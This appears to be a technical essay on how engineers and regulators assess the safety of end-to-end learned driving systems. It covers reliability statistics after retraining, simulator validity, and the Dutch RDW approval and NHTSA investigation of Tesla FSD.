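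A better detector can even make the car less safe. If the old detector placed every vehicle two metres too close and engineers tuned the braking to match, a detector that reports the correct distance will make the unchanged planner stop the car two metres closer to the vehicle ahead. With a perception interface, engineers can at least renew the evidence with little effort by running the new detector on old recordings and giving its object records to the planner.

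Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, measured a similar effect on a checking channel. They trained an end-to-end model to drive in the simulator CARLA and saved five versions during training. The checker, a conventional lidar program that triggered emergency braking, stayed the same throughout. Each version drove 2,400 scenarios without the checker. The researchers then replayed the drives with emergency braking enabled for the last two seconds before each crash. These are the averages for two of the versions:

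| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the checker | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Share of crashes the checker prevented | 74.5% | 57.8% |
| Crashes per km with the checker | 0.154 | 0.174 |

The extra training made the model about 31 per cent safer on its own but made the complete car 13 per cent less safe. The fifth version avoided many crashes that the checker would have prevented anyway, but had more crashes that the checker could not prevent. An analyst who assumed that the checker still prevented the same share of crashes would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, 39 per cent below the actual rate.

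These cars crashed about every two kilometres, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect exists, not as an estimate of how common it is in real cars. It still shows that, after every retraining, engineers must remeasure what share of the model's failures the checker misses, even if the checker hasn't changed.

The claim about end-to-end models is sound as a claim about what engineers can rule out. A little retraining may leave most of the model's behaviour unchanged, but engineers cannot tell from the design which parts stayed the same. In *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), Bloomfield and colleagues therefore consider it probably infeasible to use data from earlier versions to support a reliability claim for machine-learned components.

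### Starting the count again

The strictest option is to discard the operating record from before retraining. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) write in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Weast also assumes that a software update restarts the validation of a sensing system.

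In the running example, the new version would need another 33 million hours without a collision. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive an hour a day would take about nine years. Tesla's much larger fleet could do it in weeks, but only if all its cars ran the same version.

A manufacturer can limit the danger during this period by releasing the new version in stages. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini propose using the safe operation so far to justify each increase in scale in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (2022). By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a version that has driven 900,000 hours without a collision has about a 90 per cent chance of driving another 100,000 without one. Staging exposes fewer people to a bad version but does not reduce the total number of hours needed.

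### Carrying over part of the evidence

Salako and colleagues think the identical-system rule is too strict. Small changes rarely make a system much less reliable, so the old record is still relevant, if a little less so. They and others have extended conservative Bayesian inference to changed systems. In one such extension, *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020), engineers state how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one, and the calculation combines this confidence with the failure-free records of both.

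Suppose engineers are 90 per cent confident, averaged over everything they consider possible, that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. The other 10 per cent might consist of cases in which the old version was exceptionally safe and the new one is not. A long clean record makes it more likely that the old version was exceptionally safe, and so makes these cases more likely too. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, show that the guaranteed confidence in the new version can then fall as the old version's record grows.

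They avoid this with a stronger condition, "unconditional improvement", which requires that the new version be no worse than the old one with probability φ, whatever the old one's true failure rate. If the old version has an extremely long failure-free record, the guaranteed confidence in the new one approaches the value from the earlier formula for a single version, with φ replacing the initial confidence that the model fails at most once per million demands. Engineers with only 50 per cent initial confidence needed 368,000 failure-free demands to be 95 per cent confident in the limit of 9 per million. If they are also 90 per cent confident that the update is an unconditional improvement, the new version needs only about 93,000. If φ is 95 per cent, it needs no testing, so an assessor should examine the reasons for φ very carefully.

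A high φ is easiest to justify when engineers add an independent checker that acts only when the old system would have failed, because the new system's failures are then a subset of the old one's. Fixing a known defect is another good reason for a high φ. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues also suggest comparing the two designs by fault tree analysis, but this is not possible for changes inside a monolithic model. A developer could instead set φ from its update history, for example at 90 per cent if 18 of the last 20 updates made the car no worse, but it would need an accurate failure rate for each of those versions to know that. Many updates also aim to improve comfort or speed, which is no reason to expect better safety.

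A change of surroundings is easier to handle than retraining. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that drives in the same city with the same software, first in winter and then in summer. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. They leave software updates to future work. A new season mainly changes how common each driving situation is, and an analyst can correct for this with weather and traffic data. That correction doesn't work for retraining, which changes the failure rates within the situations.

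Old records must also be detailed enough to reuse. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, considered logs that record when a checker was wrong but not whether it braked needlessly or failed to brake. They found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when analysts try to use them cautiously.

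### Looking for cases that became worse

In regression testing, engineers run the old and new versions through the same fixed set of situations and compare the results case by case. This can reveal problems that an average hides. The following invented figures extend the earlier division by driving situation, with overturned lorries as a separate class:

| Situation | Share of demands | Failures per million in this situation, old → new | Contribution per million demands, old → new |
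|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 90% | 2 → 1 | 1.8 → 0.9 |
| Night | 8% | 10 → 5 | 0.8 → 0.4 |
| Glare | 2% | 200 → 100 | 4.0 → 2.0 |
| Overturned lorry | 0.01% | 1,000 → 20,000 | 0.1 → 2.0 |
| Total | about 100% | | 6.7 → 5.3 |

The update reduces total failures by about a fifth, and both versions meet the limit of 9 per million. But the new version fails 20 times as often when it meets an overturned lorry. A road test of 333,000 demands would include only about 33 such lorries, and the new version would have roughly an even chance of handling all of them correctly. In a fixed set with 500 overturned lorries, the new version would fail about 10 times on average, and the old version once or not at all.

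On average, the new version still fails 1.4 fewer times per million demands, but this depends on where people use the car. In a region with three times as many overturned lorries, the new version would fail 9.3 times per million demands and exceed the limit, while the old one would fail 6.9 times. Engineers who know about the problem can add such lorries to the training data or ensure that the checking channel detects them.

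A fixed set cannot replace a measurement of the total failure rate. If engineers find no new failures in 100,000 representative situations, the zero-failure bound still allows 30 new failures per million, more than three times the limit. The set also becomes less useful once developers train the model on the cases it failed, because the model may learn those cases without improving on similar ones. Developers should therefore keep part of the set out of training.

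Recordings also can't show how an encounter would end if the new version brakes earlier or steers differently from the car that made the recording, because the images would no longer match the new version's position. Engineers need a simulator for that.

### Simulated sensor data

A modular planner can drive in a simulator that supplies only a list of objects and their positions, as in the SafetyNet tests. An end-to-end model needs camera images, and lidar or radar data if the car has those sensors, so the simulator must generate new sensor data after each action the model takes. Errors in the generated images therefore affect the result. If the simulator shows a grey car against low sun more clearly than a real camera would, the model may brake in the simulation but fail to brake on the road.

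Current generators are themselves large learned models, often called world models. They predict what the sensors will record next, given what they have recorded so far and how the car moves. Wayve, Waymo and Tesla have each built one:

- Wayve's *GAIA-2* (2025) generates video for several cameras at once, and engineers can control the scene. Its successor, GAIA-3, came out in December 2025 and is meant for evaluating driving models as well as producing video.
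- The Waymo World Model, which Waymo (2026) announced in February, generates both camera and lidar data. It is an adaptation of Genie 3, a general model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Engineers can change the car's route, the road layout, other road users and the weather. One of Waymo's examples is a broken-down truck that faces the wrong way and blocks the road.
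- Ashok Elluswamy described Tesla's generator in October 2025. It predicts what the car's cameras will show after each action, so engineers can test a new version of FSD on situations from earlier drives.

Waymo says that simulators which only reconstruct a recorded drive break down visually when the simulated car strays too far from the original route, while its own generator can fill in what the cameras did not record. This makes more tests possible, but the generated parts cannot be checked against a recording.

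If a company trains the generator and the driving model on recordings from the same fleet, the two can share gaps in their training data, just as a model and its checker can. Waymo's use of general video should reduce this problem for camera images, though probably less for lidar. GAIA-2 can also take internal features from Wayve's driving model. If engineers use these features to set up a test, a vehicle that the features barely represent may also be missing from the generated scene.

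*Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) lists further sources of error, namely differences between simulated and real driving in rendering, vehicle dynamics, sensor noise, calibration and the behaviour of other road users. *ZYT-World* (2026) recommends matching the simulated cameras to those of the production car in number, position, resolution and image statistics, so that differences do not reach the driving model as perception errors. Developers train generators on real recordings, but in a long simulation the generator must continue from its own earlier output. *HelloWorld* (2026) reports that its design does not eliminate this mismatch.

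A simulation also needs realistic physics and behaviour, not just realistic images. *WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) compared driving world models and found that none was best in every respect. Models with convincing textures often violated physics, and those with stable geometry showed less realistic behaviour. In the running example, a stationary vehicle that looked perfect but drifted sideways as the car approached would invalidate the test.

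### Agreement between simulated and real driving

According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Wayve says early studies show that tests in GAIA-3 closely mirror real driving, and that the share of synthetic tests it has to reject has fallen fivefold. The article gives no figure for how closely the tests match. EVMagz describes the studies as internal and says a project called DriveSafeSim is examining whether such models are suitable for formal safety evaluation. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluations with its announcement. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate way to judge a world model for safety-critical use. The public evidence is therefore too weak for an analyst to enter a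 simulated failure rate in a fault tree as if it had been measured on the road.

Even a high agreement figure could be misleading. If the model fails on 9 demands per million, a simulator that always predicted success would agree with reality in 99.999 per cent of encounters. The analyst therefore needs to know what share of real failures the simulator reproduces. If it reproduces only 60 per cent and adds no false ones, a simulated rate of 6 failures per million means a real rate of 10, which is above the limit. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the simulator reproduces at least 90 per cent of real failures, engineers would have to recreate 29 of them in simulation and see the model fail every time.

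Real failures are rare, so engineers can also compare less serious behavior, such as the distance at which the car starts to brake on a test track and in a simulation of the same track. *Drive&Gen* (2025) uses end-to-end planners to measure how realistic generated video is. This is sensible because a flaw in the video may change the planned path even if a person would never notice it, and an obvious flaw may have no effect. Both comparisons are most useful in the difficult conditions that cause failures, since good agreement in daylight is weak evidence of good agreement in glare.

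### Importance sampling

Simulation is also too slow to reproduce ordinary driving on the scale a fault tree needs. ZYT-World generates 4 frames a second for seven cameras on two graphics processors. Tesla's cameras run at 36 frames a second, so generating an hour of driving at that rate would take nine hours, and generating 33 million hours would take 10,000 such pairs of processors more than three years. *X-World* (2026) notes that developers still evaluate end-to-end systems mainly by driving on real roads.

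Importance sampling reduces the work by testing rare, dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correcting for this. Each failure counts with the weight

w = share of the situation in real traffic / share of the situation in the tests

Take the new version's failures with overturned lorries. These lorries make up one in 10,000 real demands, and the model fails on one in 50 of them, or 2 failures per million demands overall. In ordinary random tests, engineers would need 10 million simulated encounters to see about 20 such failures. Suppose instead that they run 10,000 encounters and put an overturned lorry in 1,000 of them. They will again see about 20 failures, and each has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.1, or one in 1,000. The estimate is

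20 × 0.001 / 10,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁶

This gives the correct rate with a thousandth of the tests, but only if we know how common overturned lorries are, which simulation cannot show. If they are three times as common as assumed, the true failure rate is three times the estimate.

The method fails if the tests leave out a dangerous part of real traffic. Suppose that all 1,000 simulated lorries lie with their undersides towards the car, but that one in five real ones lies with its roof towards it, and the model fails on half of those. They add

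0.0001 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 × 10⁻⁶

failures per demand, more than the limit for the whole model. No simulated lorry lies that way, so the estimate stays at about 2 × 10⁻⁶ however many tests the engineers run. More tests only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value.

Engineers can reduce this risk by drawing some of the tests at random from recorded traffic. If these make up a tenth of all tests, every situation in the recordings has some chance of appearing, and no failure can have a weight above 10. But in a set of 10,000 tests, the 1,000 random encounters would have only about a 1 in 50 chance of including a lorry with its roof towards the car. Salako and Muhammad point out that methods of this kind typically require validated simulation models or detailed data, so importance sampling cannot correct for a generator that renders the lorry wrongly.

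## What approval and defect authorities have asked for

European countries allow a car on the road only after a vehicle authority has approved its type. The Dutch authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD Supervised on 10 April 2026 after studying how the complete car and its driver behave. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and the regulator, NHTSA, checks them once they are in use. NHTSA is investigating FSD crashes in poor visibility and has asked Tesla how far the system can see. RDW points out that European and American cars run different software versions, so one authority's findings do not automatically apply to the other's cars.

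### Why FSD needed an exemption

UN Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which steer, brake and accelerate while the driver remains responsible. In *ADAS L2 developments*, a presentation for RDW dated 1 June 2026, Gouweleeuw and Mostert say that end-to-end systems may not meet all of the regulation's requirements.

One reason is that engineers sometimes cannot practically bind an end-to-end model to specific limits. In a modular system, a programmer can write a maximum sideways acceleration into the planner, but an end-to-end model has no line of code for it. This reason is weaker for limits on the car's motion, because a limiter placed after the model can still cap speed or steering force. It is stronger for a rule such as "change lanes only if the gap behind is long enough", because a device that enforces this rule has to detect the gap itself.

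The other reason concerns testing. In a traditional approval test, the car repeats a prescribed manoeuvre a few times and should get the same result each time. A learned model may react to small differences in light or position. If it fails one run in 20, it has an 86 per cent chance of passing three runs in a row. Testers would need 59 clean runs of a single manoeuvre to show with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in 20 runs.

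The Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), similarly explains that some of FSD's exemptions exist because current law does not fully fit an end-to-end system that works as a single entity instead of as separate parallel functions. Other deviations are unrelated to the model's structure. For example, FSD lets drivers take their hands off the wheel outside motorways, and it can adapt its speed to other traffic when the speed limit is uncertain.

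### The "equivalent level of safety" test

Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law, Regulation 2018/858, allows exemptions for new technologies that are incompatible with existing rules. The manufacturer must meet three conditions:

- It states why the technology is incompatible with the rules.
- It describes the safety and environmental implications, and the measures that ensure "at least an equivalent level of safety" to the requirements it wants to be exempt from.
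- It presents test descriptions and results that prove this equivalence.

The conditions specify no failure rate or method of analysis. The comparison they require is hard to express in a fault tree because the benchmark is a rule, and most rules have no collision rate attached. The authority has to judge how much risk the old rule prevented and whether the new measures prevent as much. Article 39 is not limited to end-to-end systems. According to RDW, Ford used it for BlueCruise, which allows hands-off driving on motorways.

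RDW's claim of equivalence depends on the driver. In April, RDW wrote that continuous strict monitoring of the driver makes FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems". In June, it gave the same reason for the weaker claim that FSD is "at least as safe" as those systems, which is closer to what Article 39 requires. Traficom likewise calls the driver's monitoring and intervention the system's primary means of managing risk.

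An authority can reasonably approve a driving system because a driver supervises it, but a fault tree should count that supervision in the driver's branch of the AND gate.

### RDW's assessment

Gouweleeuw and Mostert describe an assessment with several parts, each of which bears on a different part of a fault tree:

| Part of the assessment | What it can contribute to a fault tree |
|---|---|
| Audit of the safety management system | Confidence that the company controls mistakes in data, training and updates |
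| Review of the safety concept, at the start and the end | Hazards, safeguards and possible shared causes |
| Check of the simulation tools | Grounds for accepting or rejecting simulated results |
| Tests on a track | Behaviour in chosen encounters |
| Driving on public roads | Behaviour in ordinary traffic |
| Monitoring after approval | Situations that the analysis left out |

The right-hand column is an interpretation, since the presentation does not mention fault trees. A fault tree would naturally belong in the review of the safety concept, but that part of an approval is confidential.

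RDW spent more than 18 months assessing FSD. It reports more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, in conditions including busy city traffic and extreme weather, and more than 1,000 test runs of its own. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with FSD. It compared test vehicles that had FSD with the newest Teslas that did not, all of which met European safety rules. Its data experts checked how Tesla had collected the data and reviewed the company's statistical analysis.

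The programme is substantial but too small to establish a collision rate. Even if all 1,000 test runs had been encounters with a stationary vehicle and the car had passed every one, the zero-failure bound would be one failure in about 330 encounters, while the running example allows the model one in 111,000. Test runs are better for checking that the car can do something at all.

The 1.8 million kilometres have the same limitation. In Tesla's later European figures, manual drivers had about one collision per 2.1 million kilometres. A car with FSD that was exactly as dangerous would therefore have about a 42 per cent chance of covering 1.8 million kilometres without a collision. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that FSD was no worse would take about 6.2 million kilometres without a collision. RDW must have relied partly on more frequent events, such as interventions or hard braking, or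 on its judgement of the safeguards. It has not said which was decisive.

The cars without FSD were a good comparison group in one respect, because they met European rules and so had the emergency braking that is mandatory on every new car. The benefit of that braking is therefore not attributed to FSD. However, the cars with FSD were test vehicles. If trained test drivers supervised them, the results may look better than those of customers who have used the system for months.

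### The dispute over Tesla's figures

Reuters asked 11 traffic safety researchers about the statistics Tesla had shown to regulators, and ten called the statistics misleading marketing, according to DutchNews' *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*. The infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, answered questions about them in the Dutch parliament on 16 June. According to the official record, *Vragenuur* (2026), he conceded that the figures were open to question but said they had played no part in RDW's assessment. He refused to suspend the approval and did not promise to release the underlying data, which might be commercially sensitive.

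RDW's own statements are harder to reconcile. In *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval*, Sterling reports that RDW told Reuters it had not relied on data submitted by Tesla. But in its June explanation, RDW said it had used Tesla's data after validating how the company collected them. Both statements can be true if RDW's answer to Reuters referred only to the disputed statistics. Outsiders cannot check whether it did, or check the statistical review, without the data.

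### Monitoring after approval

RDW has temporarily required Tesla to submit its mandatory reports monthly instead of yearly. Gouweleeuw and Mostert say that monitoring has to fit each exemption, and that RDW assesses how software updates affect the exemptions. This assessment matters more for FSD than for a system in which engineers can update modules separately.

Monthly reports will reveal a striking new kind of failure sooner, but not a modest rise in the collision rate. Dutch customers drove about 24 million kilometres in roughly the first ten weeks, or about 11 million a month. At the collision rate of Tesla's European customers in general, a monthly report would contain 1.3 collisions on average. Even if the rate had not changed, more than a third of the reports would contain two or more. A doubled rate could therefore go unnoticed for several months, by which time Tesla might have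 replaced the software.

### The safety council's questions

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation in Brussels, put nine questions to RDW on 16 April in *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). RDW does not appear to have published a point-by-point reply, but its April and June explanations cover some of the same ground:

| ETSC's question, shortened | RDW's April and June explanations |
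|---|---|
| Can RDW publish evidence that FSD adds safety beyond mandatory emergency braking and lane keeping? | Summary of the tests and the comparison group, no results |
| How does the car judge that the driver's hands are available, for example if they hold a phone? | Sensors monitor eyes and hands; nothing on held objects |
| How reliable is this monitoring, and how does hands-off driving affect reaction times? | No figures |
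| Did anyone test FSD in other EU countries, and is it equally safe there? | Data from Europe, no breakdown by country |
| Which version of Regulation 171 applied to the rest of the system? | Not covered |
| How does RDW monitor safety in use? | Monthly reports and continuous analysis |
| Did RDW consider the US investigations into glare and red lights? | US and EU versions are not comparable |
| May drivers use FSD at night, and did RDW test this? | Not covered specifically |
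| How did RDW assess over-reliance after weeks or months of use? | Strict driver monitoring |

The answer about the US investigations is the least satisfactory. The European system also depends on cameras, which low sun affects in Rotterdam as it does in California, though the software versions may well differ. RDW could settle the point by publishing how the European version performed in glare. Tesla says that its fixed-route study in six European cities separates results by weather and by day, night and twilight, so some data on night driving exist.

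In June, ETSC also wrote to the transport ministers of countries that had not yet recognised the approval. It asked, among other things, who would investigate a serious crash, since Europe has no equivalent of the US National Transportation Safety Board. ETSC (2026) reports that RDW partly answered on 1 July, saying that if something happened in another country that had adopted the approval, RDW would discuss it with that country's authorities. A thorough investigation matters for a fault tree because one crash can reveal a shared cause that affects every car with the same software.

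### The position of other EU countries

The Dutch approval is valid only in the Netherlands until the EU authorises it, but other countries may recognise it earlier. Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania had recognised it by June. By 25 November the number had risen to nearly a dozen, Italy being the most populous of them, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026).

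EU-wide approval requires the votes of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing 65 per cent of the population. The responsible committee held no vote at two earlier meetings, and the European Commission has moved the next meeting from 1 to 15 December. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) describes a vote on that date as possible, not certain. In October, Stan's *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (2026) reported that Germany's transport minister supports rapid approval. France will also vote in favour, according to Reuters' *France to support authorisation of Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level* (2026). Germany, France and Italy together have nearly half of the EU's population. However, Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reported on 2 December that the Commission still wanted further safety changes before approval.

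The most visible objection concerns speed. FSD originally let drivers set a margin of up to 50 per cent above the detected speed limit. Sweden indicated in June that it might oppose recognition over the system's handling of speed limits. In September, ETSC called on governments to reject both the margin and the function that adapts speed to other traffic (*Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules*, 2026). RDW has since approved reducing the margin to 10 per cent (Afonso, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, 2026). It has also approved a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving.

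An authority can demand and test such a limit without knowing the model's internal structure. The limit also makes the model's task easier, because the car can detect a stationary vehicle considerably later and still stop. On a road with a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour, the highest permitted setting falls from 150 to 110, which reduces the braking distance from that setting by 46 per cent.

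The Finnish agency Traficom raised other concerns when it described its assessment in June. Drivers whose hands are off the wheel need an extra step to take over, and the wheel may be turning at that moment. The agency was also examining sudden errors on slippery roads and overtaking where bends and hills block the view. It said a system based on deep learning may perform poorly in situations it was not trained for. An analyst could enter all of these situations in a fault tree and measure them from outside the system.

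If the Commission authorises the exemption, it must adapt the ordinary rules to the new technology. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which other manufacturers can use the adapted rules. The evidence that authorities accept for FSD may therefore influence what they later expect from Wayve and others.

### The US investigation into poor visibility

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD in October 2024, after four reported crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, the last stage before the agency either closes a case or seeks a recall. The alleged defect is that FSD fails to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded its cameras and fails to warn the driver properly.

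NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which summarizes the preliminary evaluation, lists nine crashes, including one that killed a person and another that caused an injury. That evaluation covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles. The engineering analysis covers about 3.2 million, according to the Chinese news outlet 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026).

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not recognise the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until just before impact. In Tesla's responses, the investigators found more crashes in similar surroundings. In each of these, the agency writes, FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path".

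This is close to the event "perception misses the vehicle" in a conventional fault tree. It does not prove that the current model has a separate perception part. The investigation covers every version of FSD, and the fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, before customers received the end-to-end version 12. The investigators may also have inferred the missed vehicles from recorded object displays, which could be auxiliary outputs in a later version.

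The nine crashes do not provide a failure rate either. NHTSA reports that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for crashes, so the true number may be higher. Tesla estimated that a later update to its degraded-visibility detector might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla began work on that update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA.

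### The figures NHTSA requested

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The eighth request is for the greatest distance at which the system can detect an object, the greatest distance at which it can classify one, and the accuracy with which it measures relative speed. NHTSA asked for each figure in clear conditions, fog, smoke, and glare or direct sunlight.

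If these figures do not exist, NHTSA allows Tesla to provide comparable test or validation data instead. If Tesla has none, it must describe in detail how it expects performance to differ from ideal conditions, and on what basis. NHTSA's definition of "object and event detection and response" includes both recognising an object and reacting to it. This is broad enough for an end-to-end system because it covers perception as something the car must do, without requiring a separate component to do it.

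Other requests would also help a fault tree analyst:

| Information requested | Use in a fault tree |
|---|---|
| Detection distance in each kind of visibility | Highest speed from which the car can still stop |
| Correct results, misses and false alarms of the visibility detectors | Miss rate and false alarm rate of a safeguard |
| Time from the first sign of poor visibility to the warning | Time left for the driver to react |
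| Changes made to reduce unnecessary braking, with any trade-offs | Link between missed vehicles and collisions from behind |
| Monthly mileage by driving mode | Basis for a crash rate |
| Expected and actual crash reduction after each update | Whether older evidence still applies |

Suppose that a system detects a stationary vehicle in glare at 60 metres at most, needs half a second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It can then stop from a speed v, in metres per second, if

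0.5v + v² / 12 ≤ 60

The highest such speed is 24 metres per second, or about 86 kilometres an hour. A car that drives faster in glare will hit the vehicle even if the system detects it at the maximum distance. This check is useful, but it gives no failure rate, because a maximum distance does not show how often the system detects the vehicle at 60 metres, at 20 metres or not at all.

For an end-to-end model, it is also uncertain what the distance means. If Tesla measures it from the objects on a display, it describes an output that may not qualify as a basic event, because the car's path need not depend on that output. A better measure would be the distance at which the car starts to brake on a test track. This covers everything from the camera to the brakes, and could probably count as the "comparable" data that NHTSA accepts.

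The visibility detectors are more promising as basic events, because their task is narrow. Two people can agree on whether the sun was shining into the camera and whether a warning appeared. In the earlier example, model failures in glare contribute 4 × 10⁻⁶ per demand. Suppose drivers correct 90 per cent of these failures after a timely warning and none without one. The uncorrected failures then contribute 0.58 × 10⁻⁶ per demand if the detector gives a timely warning in 95 per cent of the failures, and 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ if it does so in only half of them.

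The counts that NHTSA requests may still not supply the right percentage for the fault tree. They describe the detectors' performance on Tesla's datasets, while the tree needs their performance in the encounters where the driving model fails. NHTSA also asks for mileage by driving mode and vehicle model but not by visibility, so nobody could use those figures to calculate crashes per kilometre in glare.

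For each individual crash, NHTSA asks for video, a recreation of what the car's screen would have shown, and a rendering of the planned path with the relevant road users. These can help investigators narrow down the cause to some extent. If the screen showed the vehicle ahead and the planned path still led into it, missed detection is an unlikely explanation, but if the vehicle was missing from the screen, the cause remains open.

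Tesla had to respond by 12 August or request an extension, and faced a penalty of up to $27,874 a day if it failed to comply. It does not appear to have published a reply, and by early December there was no sign of a recall arising from EA26002. Tesla may have replied confidentially, since companies can ask NHTSA to withhold commercially sensitive information.

The letter shows that a defect authority still wants perception figures for a system whose maker describes it as a single network. But NHTSA wants the figures in order to explain a particular kind of crash, and did not require them before the cars went on the road. RDW has not mentioned detection distances in its public explanations. Neither authority has publicly asked Tesla for a perception failure rate, which a conventional fault tree needs.

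### Fault trees in UN Regulations 157 and 171

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, such as BMW's Personal Pilot L3, in which the car drives itself on motorways and the driver takes over on request. The manufacturer must show the authority how the system controls hazards, using an analysis that works both from hazards down to the design and from the design up to hazards. The regulation lists fault tree analysis as one possible basis, alongside FMEA and STPA, and allows similar methods, so a fault tree is not mandatory. The audit rules in Regulation 171, which apply to supervised systems, take the same approach.

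The manufacturer also has to describe the system's units and the signals between them. A unit is whatever the analysis treats as a single entity, so a learned model that takes in sensor data and outputs a path can be one unit. This matches the fault tree that has a single basic event for the model. The authority can accept this description and still object if the analysis does not explain what happens when the path is wrong.

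### UN Regulation 185

UN negotiators adopted the text of Regulation 185 in June 2026. The regulation will cover automated driving systems in general, not just the motorway function in Regulation 157. It combines a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management system, several kinds of test, and in-service monitoring. RDW's assessment of FSD Supervised had much the same structure, although that is a driver assistance system and remains under Regulation 171.

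The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July. It counts as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object. It would take effect the same day, except in countries that object or give notice that they will not apply it yet. The United States is not a party to the agreement, so its manufacturers will continue to certify their own cars there.

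A safety case gives the manufacturer of an end-to-end system more freedom than a list of fixed limits does. The manufacturer could use road data and simulation to argue that the complete car is safe, and use fault trees only for the hardware and the checking channel. This also makes the authority's work harder, because an assessor can measure whether a car stays below a speed limit but has to judge whether 500 simulated encounters with overturned lorries are enough.

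This regulation would matter most to Tesla or Wayve if they removed the driver. They could then no longer use the argument that RDW accepted for FSD Supervised, which relied on strict monitoring of an attentive human.

### Safety analysis in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083

Two recent ISO documents describe in more detail how a manufacturer might support such a case. They are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, deals directly with learned parts and covers danger caused by systematic errors, random hardware errors, or inadequate output from an AI element.

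Developers first derive safety requirements for the AI element from those for the vehicle. They then analyse which errors could violate these requirements, what could cause the errors, and which measures would prevent or control them. The training and test data need a similar analysis, for example to check whether rare vehicles are missing. The results support an assurance argument, which forms the AI part of the safety case. Fault trees, FMEA and STPA can contribute to these analyses.

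If a driving system has a separate detector, a developer can write a requirement such as "report a stationary vehicle at 100 metres" and analyse how the detector might violate it. A monolithic model has no such component, so the requirement has to be about the driving path. The analysis can still trace a path that runs into a stationary vehicle back to glare, missing training data or rounded weights, but it does not give a failure rate for each cause.

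ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, covers the design, verification and validation of complete automated driving systems that do not need constant supervision. It would apply to a driverless version of FSD, but not to the supervised one. A developer who follows both documents has to analyze what could make the learned model fail and also validate the car as a whole, so neither good detector results nor a clean road record would be enough.
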